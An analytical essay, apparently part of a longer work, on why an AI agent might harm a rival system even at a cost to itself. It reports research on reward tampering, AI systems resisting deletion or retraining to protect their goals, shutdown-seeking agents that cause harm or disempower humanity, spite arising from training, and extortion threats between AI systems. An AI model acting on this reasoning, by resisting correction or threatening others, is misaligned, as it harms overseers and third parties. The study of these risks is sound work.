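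*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) provides a partial test by comparing four agents that each seek something different: reward, a specified goal, correct predictions of its inputs, or knowledge. Each has access to a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets it rewrite its inputs before they reach it. The reward-seeker programs the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 forever, at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it could expect without using the box. For r = 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

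Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by letting the environment read and change their code. Because the box already supplies full reward, the reward-seeker can lose only the code that operates the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best possible reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code. If A were such an agent, it would give up 4 units of capacity to stop B from tampering with it, but it would not accept its own destruction for any amount of harm to B.

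The goal-seeker can also use the box to show itself a success that never happened, because Ring and Orseau define its goal by what it observes. To do this for long enough, it may first seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The prediction-seeker uses the box to give itself predictable inputs, though this blinds it to approaching danger.

Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it can't be reduced to a survival agent, because staying alive doesn't guarantee learning anything. It still tries to survive, because it can't learn once it is destroyed.

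These results support the inference about reward-maximisers. They do not test whether an agent would destroy itself to cause a later effect on the world, because all four agents value only events in their own histories. An agent willing to destroy itself for that reason would need preferences about events it will never observe, and would have to rely entirely on its forecast that B's machines would fail.

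A system trained with rewards does not necessarily try to maximise reward. Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. If A's company had rewarded it for filling orders, A might similarly come to want B off the line, even when it expected no further reward.

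### Losing its goals

For an agent that cares about the world, a change of goals can be worse than destruction. Omohundro considers the utility function the most precious part of a system. His chess robot would resist having its goals extended to checkers, because it would then play less chess. If the company responds to the fault by deleting A, A's goal loses the 10 units that A's future work would have contributed. If the company instead retrains A to help B, and the retrained A sets back the old goal by 3 units, the total loss is 13 units.

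Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that an agent protects its goals only if it evaluates the future in a particular way. They imagine a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface, through which it can replace its own utility function with one that always returns the maximum value of 1. What it does next depends on how it judges the result:

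- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It makes the change, since every future will look perfect to it afterwards. In the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy this.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't realise that the change will affect how it acts. It is indifferent to the change and may make it by accident.
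- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts how its altered self would act. It refuses, because a future self that is satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues count physical damage as self-modification because it also changes how the agent will act, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Only the realistic agent can apply the break-even rule properly to such damage. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that the damage will change how it acts, which is the same failure that causes the anvil problem. The hedonistic agent may count the loss of its original goals as a gain.

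A realistic agent protects its goals for the sake of what they will bring about, so it may give up part of them if that achieves more than trying to keep them all. Omohundro expects a defeated military system to accept a modification that preserves some of its goals rather than be destroyed, and a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. Similarly, if A has lost its fight with B, it may have to choose between being deleted and serving B while spending half its time on its old goal. By serving B, it keeps about 5 of its 10 units.

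Salib argues that AI systems may also decline to improve themselves in order to protect their goals, because a more capable successor might have different goals. In his example, an AI rewarded for producing paperclips has learned to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a better successor with the same rewards, but the successor learns to value casting paperclips instead. This is progress by the makers' standard, but the first AI now has a powerful competitor for metal. To copy its learned goal rather than the reward signal, the AI would have to find that goal among billions of parameters and understand it.

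Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they know how to avoid it, and therefore to prefer to pause. This argument about incentives applies only to systems that compare their present goals with those of a successor. He also allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor perfectly aligned with its priorities. As in the earlier example of the copy, the choice depends on the chance that whatever comes after A will carry on A's work.

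Salib's argument also shows a weakness in that example. He thinks AI systems will usually learn goals that refer to themselves, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. An exact copy can replace A if A just wants orders to be filled. But if A wants to fill them itself, the copy is another rival for the same orders, and A loses the full 10 units when it's destroyed. So whether copies make an AI system more willing to destroy itself depends on whether its goal refers to itself, which its developers may not know.

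### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose to build AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would put obstacles between the AI and its off switch, and remove them once it had done its work. For example, they might lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, which would both remove the danger and reveal it. Goldstein and Robinson add that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing, and that an agent that has shut down can't go on accumulating resources to ensure its success.

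Martin and colleagues had suggested a similar tripwire based on negative rewards, but warned that a suicidal agent would pose its own safety risk. An agent might also seek shutdown without anyone intending it to. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. In an earlier version of the paper, Thornley adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

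In the power-line example, A accepts its own loss because harming B helps with something else. A shutdown-seeking A would instead harm B to bring about its own loss. Suppose the company switches off any system that attacks a neighbour. A might then cause the fault, and B's loss of 8 units, to get itself switched off. It would have no reason to do so if the company were already about to switch it off. The threat of shutdown would encourage this A to attack, though it could deter an A that needed to survive.

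Goldstein and Robinson discuss this as a problem of manipulation. An AI built to draw cute animals might produce disturbing images to get someone to turn it off. They reply that the designers could then change its environment so that doing its work became the easier way to reach shutdown. One method is a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI running for a while with so little computing power that it can do almost nothing, even to hasten the end. The company could do the same to A after a fault, and A would learn that attacking B was a slow way to get what it wanted. People could also agree to switch the AI off as soon as it started causing trouble. They would lose its services, but it would have no further reason to harm anyone.

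Those remedies suit harms that people can survive and learn from. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. They also consider an AI that fears it will get only one chance to shut itself down, and so disempowers humanity first. They think it would usually do better to try shutting down right away, since people might stop it during the takeover attempt. How much an AI destroyed could also depend on its self-model. If it regarded every copy of itself and every similar system as part of itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none of them ever ran again.

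## Wanting another's loss for its own sake

So far, A has wanted B's loss only for what it led to, such as new orders or A's own shutdown. A spiteful A would want to frustrate B as an end in itself, though perhaps only under some conditions, as Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023).

### The price of another's loss

The simplest model of spite adds one term to A's utility. If a is A's material payoff and b is B's, then

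U = a − αb,

where α is the weight A gives to B's payoff. A selfish agent has an α of 0, a spiteful agent has a positive α, and an altruist has a negative one.

Suppose an act makes A lose c and B lose d. Then a = −c and b = −d, so U = αd − c. Doing nothing gives U = 0, so A acts when α is greater than c/d, the amount A loses for each unit B loses. In the power-line example this ratio is 4/8, so A causes the fault if α is above 0.5. With an α of 0.6, U is 0.6 × 8 − 4 = 0.8. If the fault made B lose only 6 units, U would be 3.6 − 4 = −0.4, and A would leave the line alone.

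A needs less spite to attack when it has other reasons to do so. If A would also gain orders worth 3 units from B's loss, it causes the fault when 3 + 8α is greater than 4, which means when α is above 0.125.

Spite can also make an agent turn down a gain. Suppose A and B could share a repair that would give A 3 units and B 6. With an α of 0.6, A values the repair at 3 − (0.6 × 6) = −0.6, so it refuses and forgoes its own 3 units. Macé and colleagues worry about spite partly for this reason. A spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less than a selfish one would and values winning more, so it has less reason to settle.

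In this model, B's capacity stands in for what B wants, but the two can differ. If B were one of Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking systems, an A that wanted to frustrate B would keep B running. To be spiteful in the full sense, A needs some idea of B's goals as well as of B's machines.

An agent might also enjoy the act of destroying rather than the damage. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments on destructive behaviour and gives the two motives separate terms in its utility function. If A valued only the act, it would look for the fault that would harm A least, however little B lost.

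### Vengeance and hostility to groups

The weight α can vary with the target and with what the target has done. Macé and colleagues distinguish spite towards all other agents from vengefulness and from spite towards a particular group. A vengeful A might have an α of 0 towards B until B took one of its customers, and 0.6 from then on. An A with group spite might have an α of 0.6 towards every system made by B's developer and 0 towards everyone else. Either could pass a long series of tests if none included the provocation or the developer that triggers its spite.

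Vengeance is easy to confuse with punishment that serves a purpose. If A punishes B so that B will behave better, A does not want B's loss for its own sake. The difference shows when B is about to close down for good and nobody will ever learn who caused the fault. A then has nothing to gain from causing the fault if it punishes only to deter, but a vengeful A still causes it.

People often behave as the vengeful A does. Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to do others great harm is rare in humans, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. They cite research in which people based punishments more on the original wrong than on how the punishment would affect future behaviour, and took revenge on partners they knew they would not meet again. Hostility to a group can also depend on how peers behave. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in eastern Slovakia in which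 adolescents were more than twice as likely to copy a peer's destructive behaviour when the victim was Roma. When their peers behaved peacefully, the discrimination almost disappeared.

### Whether anyone can want the bad

According to a long tradition in philosophy, people want things only "under the guise of the good", meaning that they see whatever they want as good in some way. If this is true of all agents, A can't want B's loss simply as a loss.

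The most persuasive version of this objection is about when we can understand behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. It doesn't claim that spiteful people believe they are behaving well. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but for no purpose. We can't make sense of this until he tells us what is desirable about having it. Warren Quinn later imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he doesn't want to hear anything. The man has a strong disposition, but it gives him no reason to turn on a radio. By the same argument, an α of 0.6 would dispose A to trip the line, but A would not be pursuing B's loss unless A saw something good in that loss, for instance that B deserved it.

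Michael Stocker (1979), in *Desiring the Bad*, replies that people's desires often differ from their values. Someone in despair may see that a thing is good and not want it. Harming somebody is often exactly what a furious or envious person wants, and the victim need not be the person who caused the anger. David Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, argues that wanting something means regarding it as something to bring about, which is not the same as judging it good. He gives the example of Satan, who would be a weak figure of evil if he pursued evil only because he found some good in it.

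An agent that simply maximises a utility function can be spiteful whether or not Stocker and Velleman are right about people. If "good" just means "ranked higher", a spiteful A sees B's loss as good and trips the line for that reason. If "good" requires a judgement of value, A can be spiteful without seeing B's loss as good, because its utility function contains only a ranking. A defender of the tradition could answer that A is then no more an agent than the man with the radios. That might affect whether we blame A, but B would still lose 8 units.

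The tradition could still help predict the behavior of systems that reason in human language. A model that has learned from human writing might be more likely to harm B if it could describe the harm as deserved.

### How selection can favour spite

It is not obvious why any process would produce agents that accept a loss in order to harm others. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) starts from a question the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked in 1970, whether we would ever expect an animal to harm itself in order to harm another more.

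Hamilton's answer depends on relatedness, r, which compares how likely another animal is to carry the same genes with the average for the population. It is positive for kin, 0 for an average member of the population, and negative for animals that are less similar than average. A gene for spite can spread when its carriers harm animals with a negative r, because this leaves more room for animals that do carry it. If the act costs c and inflicts a loss d, the gene spreads when

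−r × d > c.

This is the earlier condition with −r in place of α. With the numbers in the power-line example, r would have to be below −0.5 for the condition to hold.

Biologists have found spite harder to accept than altruism because most pairs of animals have a relatedness close to average, animals recognise their close kin more easily than their most distant relations, and victims retaliate. Some of the better examples are bacteria. *Parallels and promising directions* (Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir, 2018) describes "suicide bomber" bacteria that sacrifice themselves to make a toxin much deadlier to unrelated strains than to their own. It calls the behaviour altruistic because the deaths free up resources for the bomber's kin. Whether the behaviour is better called spite or altruism, a bacterium can destroy itself and harm a third party without knowing or wanting anything.

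Selection can also favour spite without any difference in kinship, if success depends on doing better than others. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that in a finite population, a stable strategy (one that no rare alternative can displace) is spiteful. Individuals that follow it act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as raise their own, and this spite is stronger in smaller populations.

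Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, states the condition by comparing the newcomer's payoff with the average payoff of everyone else. With N individuals, each rival's payoff has a weight of 1/(N − 1) in that average, so selection acts on the newcomer as if it had an α of 1/(N − 1) towards each rival.

Suppose A and B are the only systems on the line, and the company that runs it will copy whichever does better. After the fault, A is at −4 and B is at −8, so A is 4 ahead. If there is a third system, C, which the fault doesn't affect, A is still 4 ahead of B but 4 behind C. The average of its two rivals is −4, so A has gained nothing relative to them. With a fourth system, D, also unaffected, the rivals' average rises to about −2.7 and A falls behind it. C and D benefit from B's loss as much as A does, without losing anything themselves.

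*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) applies the idea to firms with market power. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it hurts its profit-maximising competitors more, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

Ireland doubts that others would copy such a firm if it also failed. In his example, one firm loses 1, its direct rival loses 10, and two firms in another market each earn 2. The first firm does better than the other three firms' average of −2, so its strategy passes Schaffer's test, even though it lost money and the firms outside the conflict did best. Ireland therefore considers a stricter test, under which a new strategy can spread only if its user at least breaks even. If A ruined itself to ruin B, its strategy would fail that test.

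The number of bystanders matters much less if individuals compete in pairs. In Morgan and Steiglitz's model, the individual with the lower payoff in a contest may switch to its opponent's strategy, whatever the rest of the population is doing. If selection worked only in this way, A at −4 would beat B at −8 even among a million other systems. In the general version, selection favours the strategy that maximises one's own payoff minus α times the opponent's, where α measures how much success depends on the individual contest.

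Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 players who were either hawks, which fight over a resource, or doves, which share it. The resource was worth 0.4, and a fight between hawks did 0.6 in damage. With an α of 0, the population settled at 667 hawks. An α of 0.1 raised this to 815, and at 0.2 every player became a hawk, even though becoming a hawk lowers a player's average payoff once hawks are common.

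### What people will pay to destroy

People's behaviour gives some idea of how large α can be. In Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), 116 participants, mostly students, played in groups of four. They first won or lost money by betting. The two whose family names came first in the alphabet also received larger stakes and a gift, which left them with about £11 on average, compared with about £6 for the others. All four could then pay 2 to 25 pence per pound to destroy one another's money anonymously, but could not keep any of what they destroyed.

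In the main sessions, 62.5 per cent of participants paid to destroy money, and participants lost an average of 48.7 per cent of their earnings this way. The amount destroyed fell noticeably only at the highest price, and the share of participants who destroyed money did not vary reliably with the price.

Under the simple model, someone who pays 25 pence to destroy a pound has an α of at least 0.25. A needs at least 0.5, because the fault costs A the equivalent of 50 pence per pound. The model also leaves out much of what happened. The poorer participants targeted money that others had received as a gift more than money won by betting, which suggests they cared whether the money was deserved. The richer ones may have expected an attack and retaliated in advance. One wrote that he had known the others were going to "fry" him, so he destroyed their money first.

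Zizzo removed this reason for attacking first in a later experiment, reported in *Fear the Evil Eye*. He carried out the decisions of only one randomly chosen participant, so anyone whose choice counted was safe from everyone else. Almost half the participants still paid to destroy money, and they eliminated about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove envy and unfairness as motives as well. They paired 40 students so that both partners had equal expected earnings, and paid them to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's money. In one version, the partner could see how much the student had destroyed. In the other, chance also destroyed some of the money, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student was responsible. Students destroyed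 money in 8.5 per cent of decisions when the partner could see it and in 39.4 per cent when they could hide it. But destroying the money cost them nothing, so even a tiny α would have been enough to motivate it.

*The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) introduced a single-round version of the experiment, in which participants had to pay to destroy a partner's money. According to Jeon and Mago, the price was a fifth of the damage, and 25.8 per cent of participants destroyed money when they could hide it, compared with 10 per cent when they couldn't. More than half of those who destroyed money secretly expected their partner to do the same to them. In experiments with more than ten thousand people, Cahlíková, Celik Katreniak and colleagues found that participants were also more willing to pay to harm others when they decided in a group.

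Fear explains much of this behaviour. Jeon and Mago describe a game in which players could pay to disable their partner, which wiped out the partner's earnings and prevented retaliation. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players had this option and zero when only one did. Other experiments in which only one player could destroy the other's earnings found rates of 4, 11 and 15.5 per cent, though destruction was free in the one that found 11 per cent. Some people seem to harm others for its own sake, but they are a minority, and few of these experiments required them to accept a loss close to A's.

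People will also pay to harm those who help them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. More than 1,100 people, from 16 comparable groups of participants around the world, played repeatedly with the same partners. In some rounds, they could pay to reduce one another's earnings.

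In some places players punished only those who contributed little, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among the places where substantial numbers of students punished people more generous than themselves, in contrast to Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich. These students paid a fee to hurt someone whose contributions were benefiting them. Herrmann and colleagues found that in some places this was common enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment usually produces. It was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

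Antisocial punishment isn't necessarily spite. The players kept the same partners, so some may have been taking revenge for earlier punishment or trying to discourage more of it. But a record of these games would show only that people paid to hurt generous partners, so an AI system that learned from it might not learn why.

### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues think imitation of this kind is one of four ways training could make an AI system spiteful. If people retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them, a system trained to reproduce their behaviour may acquire a preference for retaliating. The same could happen to a system that tries to infer what people want. Demonstrations without malice could also have this effect. Human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and a system could learn from them to treat every gain of B's as a loss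 of its own.

Spite may also arise during training as a proxy for success. If developers run several agents together and keep only the one with the highest score, harming the others raises an agent's chance of being kept. An agent could then come to want the others' losses for their own sake, much as the AI in Salib's example came to want keys. The arithmetic of Schaffer and Ireland implies that this pressure should be strongest when few agents compete. Morgan and Steiglitz's implies that it should persist among any number of agents if developers choose winners from head-to-head matches.

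Spite may also benefit A because of what others believe about it. Suppose B can take an order worth 3 units from A, and A would respond with an α of 0.6 towards B. B then expects to lose 8 units for a gain of 3, so it leaves the order alone. A keeps its 3 units and never loses the 4 that revenge would take. Training that rewarded A for its capacity would favour this vengeful version of A, even though each act of revenge would itself be a loss. Macé and colleagues call this spite as a commitment device. The spite is useful to A, but A wants B's loss for its own sake, which is why B believes that A will go through with the fault.

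In this example, only vengefulness deters B. If A's α were always 0.6, A would cause the fault whatever B did, so B might as well take the order. B must also be able to detect A's preferences. If it can't, it takes the order, and a vengeful A loses 3 units from B's action and another 4 from its own revenge, while a forgiving A loses only the 3. Macé and colleagues note that in theoretical models of this kind, selection does not favour preferences about others when nobody can observe those preferences.

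Finally, a system may generalise badly from training that contained little or no reward for spite. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn a "grim trigger" policy, cooperating until the other side cheats and then punishing it forever. If every agent follows this policy, nobody cheats and nobody has to punish, so training has no chance to correct a punishment that is far too harsh. It may also be simpler for a system to learn to want cheats to suffer than to work out each time whether punishing them is worthwhile.

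The competitive and commitment routes require training with other agents, whereas a language model can pick up spite from human text alone. All four routes are conjectures about what training might favour, and a system can also behave spitefully without wanting anyone's loss for its own sake.

### Removing spite, and what that might cost

Macé and colleagues propose to remove the pressures behind each route:

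- To reduce competition, developers could select agents by their absolute scores instead of their rank, and replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills.
- To weaken spite's value as a commitment device, they could leave out games like Chicken, in which each player does better by standing firm if the other is likely to give way.
- To prevent imitation, they could filter out spiteful examples and instruct the people who provide demonstrations.
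- To catch bad generalisation, they could search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in them.

They also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others. In the simple model, if A has an α of 0.6 and training adds a weight of 0.2 in favour of B's payoff, A's net α falls to 0.4 and A leaves the line alone. In practice, a system need not adopt its rewards as its goals, so the added weight may not simply subtract from α.

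These measures are attractive mainly because they might work even if developers fail to give an AI system the goals they intended. An agent tends to protect its goals, so a system that starts out without spite may stay that way. This helps only if developers can predict how training shapes a system's early motivations, and if those motivations carry over into its final goals. Macé and colleagues are not confident of either, but think some of the measures take little enough effort to be worth pursuing.

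Developers would also have to recognise spite. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour in some cases, which rules out simply training a system never to harm anyone at its own expense. They call for tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment. The case of a rival about to close down for good could be a model for such a test, because deterrence has no value there.

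A less spiteful AI may also be easier to exploit. Suppose developers reduce the vengeful A's α from 0.6 to 0.4. The fault would now give A a utility of 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, so A would no longer retaliate, and a B that knew this would take the order. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) shows that when a whole group becomes more altruistic, its total payoff can't fall as long as the outcome is stable in a certain sense. This is only partly reassuring, because the result concerns the group's total rather than A's own payoff, and here only A has become more forgiving.

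Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. Other agents may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have committed to a course of action regardless. If the AI has goals its developers never intended, the developers also have less reason to mind when others exploit it. Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

Their reply is weakest where spite arose as a commitment device. Such spite could have helped the AI in training only if other agents could detect it, and if they can still detect it after training, they will also notice its removal. Where spite came from imitation or from competition for rank, nobody needed to detect it, and the AI should lose much less by removing it. Even if A needs to deter B, it doesn't have to want B's loss if it can convince B in some other way that it would cause the fault.

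## Carrying out a threat that also hurts the one who made it

Suppose A has no spite and cares only about its own capacity. It demands 6 units of capacity from B and threatens to cause the fault if B refuses. As before, A would lose 4 units from the fault and B would lose 8. A and B will never deal with each other again and nobody else will learn what happened, so A can't gain a reputation by carrying out the threat.

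### Why B refuses, and why it might pay

B moves first. If B pays, A gains 6 units and B loses 6. If B refuses, A can back down, which leaves both where they started, or cause the fault, which leaves A at −4 and B at −8.

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last choice. Once B has refused, A would lose 4 by carrying out the threat and nothing by backing down, so it backs down. B can work this out in advance, so it expects to lose 6 by giving in and nothing by refusing, and it refuses. The threat gets A nothing, even though the fault would hurt B twice as much as A.

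If B were certain that A would cause the fault, B would pay, because losing 6 units is better than losing 8. A would gain 6 units without having to cause the fault. A therefore profits from being willing to lose 4 units, as long as nobody tests that willingness.

B may give in without being certain that A will act. If B thinks A will act with probability p, it loses 8p units on average by refusing, so it gives in when p is above 0.75. A also can't get more from B than B would lose from the fault. B would refuse to hand over 9 units even if it were sure the fault would occur, and A would then be committed to a loss and gain nothing.

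A can't be certain of B either. If B pays with probability q, and A really does cause the fault when B refuses, the threat is worth

6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4

to A, which is positive when q is above 0.4. For q = 0.9 it is 5 units. A would therefore like to be an agent that carries out its threat, provided B can see that it is one. The difficulty is that A, as described, is not such an agent.

### How weakness can help

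In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that power over an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. An extra option usually does no harm, because one can ignore it, but here B refuses to pay only because A can back down. If A lost that option and B knew it, A would get its 6 units.

Attaching a penalty to an option can work as well as removing it. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's valuation and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him a total of $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

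A could bet 5 units that it won't back down. If B then refused, A would lose 4 units by causing the fault and 5 by not causing it, so it would cause the fault. Any forfeit above 4 units would have the same effect. Schelling points out that the opponent can try to undo such a bet by approaching the third party who took it. That party expects to win nothing, because A will cause the fault if B refuses. B could offer it 1 unit to cancel the bet, and would then lose 1 unit instead of 6.

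A reputation for irrationality can also make the threat more credible. In another of Schelling's examples, a man knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder expects a sane man to back down, just as B expects A to. A might therefore get more out of B if it seemed to be malfunctioning. B can also gain from limited understanding, because a threat of mutual destruction has no effect on an opponent who can't understand it.

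Schelling stresses that binding oneself is a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. If B doesn't notice A's bet, or has already bound itself to refuse, A ends up causing the fault. A can therefore make a sound threat and still face B's refusal.

### Whether a rational agent can mean it

Suppose now that A has made no bet and is working perfectly, and that B can tell when A is bluffing. To get its 6 units, A must really intend to cause the fault if B refuses.

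In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) discussed a nation in a similar position. The nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, and its enemy would probably detect a bluff. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it could be right for the nation to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but this one influences the enemy whether or not the nation carries it out, and if it prevents the attack, the nation never retaliates.

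Kavka's argument is mainly moral, and A can't claim the excuse of the nation in his argument, because A is extorting capacity, not defending itself. But the same split between intending and acting appears when only self-interest is at stake. Kavka mentions a small country that deters invasion because it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. If there is a 0.9 chance that B complies, having the intention is worth 5 units to A, but A loses 4 units by acting on it.

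However, A may not be able to form the intention. Kavka argues that a rational agent's intentions depend on its reasons for the intended act, not just on the benefits of having the intention. A can pledge to itself that it will cause the fault, but it knows that once B has refused, it will have every reason to back down, so it cannot rationally intend to keep the pledge. Kavka's nation can form the intention to retaliate only by changing its values until retaliation seems justified, for example through a programme of re-education. He calls this self-corruption, and argues that it might be the nation's duty.

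Frederick Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, raises the possibility that being rational takes more than serving whatever ends an agent happens to have. If so, a rational agent may not be able to have senseless revenge as an end.

Kavka's rational A therefore backs down if B refuses, and B, which can tell that A has no real intention to act, does refuse.

### Gauthier and Lewis on the act itself

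In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out. Duncan MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, summarises the theory this way. An intention is rational if forming it maximises the agent's expected utility, and an act is rational if intending it maximised expected utility. On this theory, because the threat was worth 5 units when A made it, it was rational for A to intend the fault, and it is still rational for A to cause it after B has refused. A would lose 4 units for no further benefit, but it would be carrying out the best plan it had available.

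Gauthier thought the usual view made rationality a handicap. A can expect to gain if it sticks to its plans, but it gets nothing from B if it judges each act by its consequences. It seems odd that an agent would do worse by its own standards because it reasons correctly.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, thought most of Gauthier's paper "just right", including its account of which cases are paradoxical. There is no paradox if A could bluff successfully or if causing the fault served some purpose. But Lewis rejected the step from approving the intention to approving the act. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so someone can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. Lewis conceded that forming the intention, which A should do, may cause A to retaliate, which it shouldn't.

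Lewis also considers an argument on Gauthier's side. An intention seems to consist partly of desire, so to really intend to cause the fault, A would have to give itself a desire to cause it. Causing the fault would then satisfy that desire, and so would be rational after all. Lewis answers that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy one desire that A had planted in itself while frustrating its other desires.

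Writers on the morality of deterrence have the same disagreement. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin (1985) writes that Kavka and Lewis treat whether a threat is justified and whether carrying it out is justified as logically independent questions. Dworkin agrees with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

Lewis and Gauthier could nevertheless agree that A will cause the fault. Lewis would call it an irrational act produced by a rational intention, and Gauthier would call it rational. What happens to B depends on whether A reconsiders after the refusal, and by what standard. A will back down if it considers only its remaining options, but will cause the fault if it considers what its plan requires, even if Lewis is right that it shouldn't.

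### Ruin over a coconut

Gauthier extended his reasoning from intentions to dispositions, which are settled tendencies to act in certain ways. He thought it was rational for an agent to act on a disposition if the agent had good reason to expect that having the disposition would make its life go better. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit attacks this view with an example he calls Your Fatal Threat.

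You and I are on a desert island, and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. You have a bomb. To make me your slave, you become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats. My only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer. Since you can see that I will ignore threats, you have no reason to make any, and I can reasonably expect my disposition to serve me well. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut.

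Gauthier once held that it is rational for me to refuse, although I know that refusing will kill me. Parfit thinks this case shows that a disposition can be worth acquiring and having even though the acts it leads to are irrational.

The example is about the person who ignores the threat, but the person who made it faces the same problem. Once I have refused, you gain nothing by exploding the bomb. Yet on Gauthier's early view, if it was rational for you to become a threat-fulfiller, it is rational for you to kill us both over a coconut. A and B could end up in the same situation with smaller losses.

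Gauthier argued that nobody can accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy doesn't require them. If A's threat succeeds, A gets its 6 units because it intended to cause the fault, and no fault occurs. If the threat fails, causing the fault doesn't make it succeed. A's loss of 4 units is an unwelcome side effect of being an agent whose threats B believes.

In another example, Parfit describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so the robber can no longer influence him with threats. While mad, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts were rational because they convinced the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and is already convinced. Burning the manuscripts now does only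 harm, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational because it comes from a useful disposition.

One could defend Gauthier's theory by its results, since only an A that believes it can threaten sincerely. Parfit answers that a useful belief can be false. Suppose a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody can act rationally without being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. That belief would be useful but false. Parfit's answer counts against the theory as an account of rationality, but it is less reassuring for B, because an A that holds a useful but false belief about rationality will still cause the fault.

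### Gauthier's retreat

Gauthier later gave up part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he compares threats with assurances, in which one agent offers to make a sacrifice for another in return for help.

Suppose B will do work today that is worth 6 units to A if A sincerely promises to do work tomorrow that will set A back 4 units. Once B has done its part, A would gain by breaking its promise, but keeping it still leaves A at +2, better than the 0 it would have had without the deal. If A instead makes a threat that fails, and carrying it out also sets A back 4 units, A ends up at −4, worse off than if it had never made the threat.

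Gauthier now uses this comparison as a test. He holds that it is rational to carry out an intention, even at a loss, only if the agent ends up better off than if it had never committed itself. Assurances usually pass this test and one-off threats fail it. B's refusal also shows A that making the threat was a mistake, however reasonable it seemed at the time, whereas an assurance that has brought the promised help has worked as planned.

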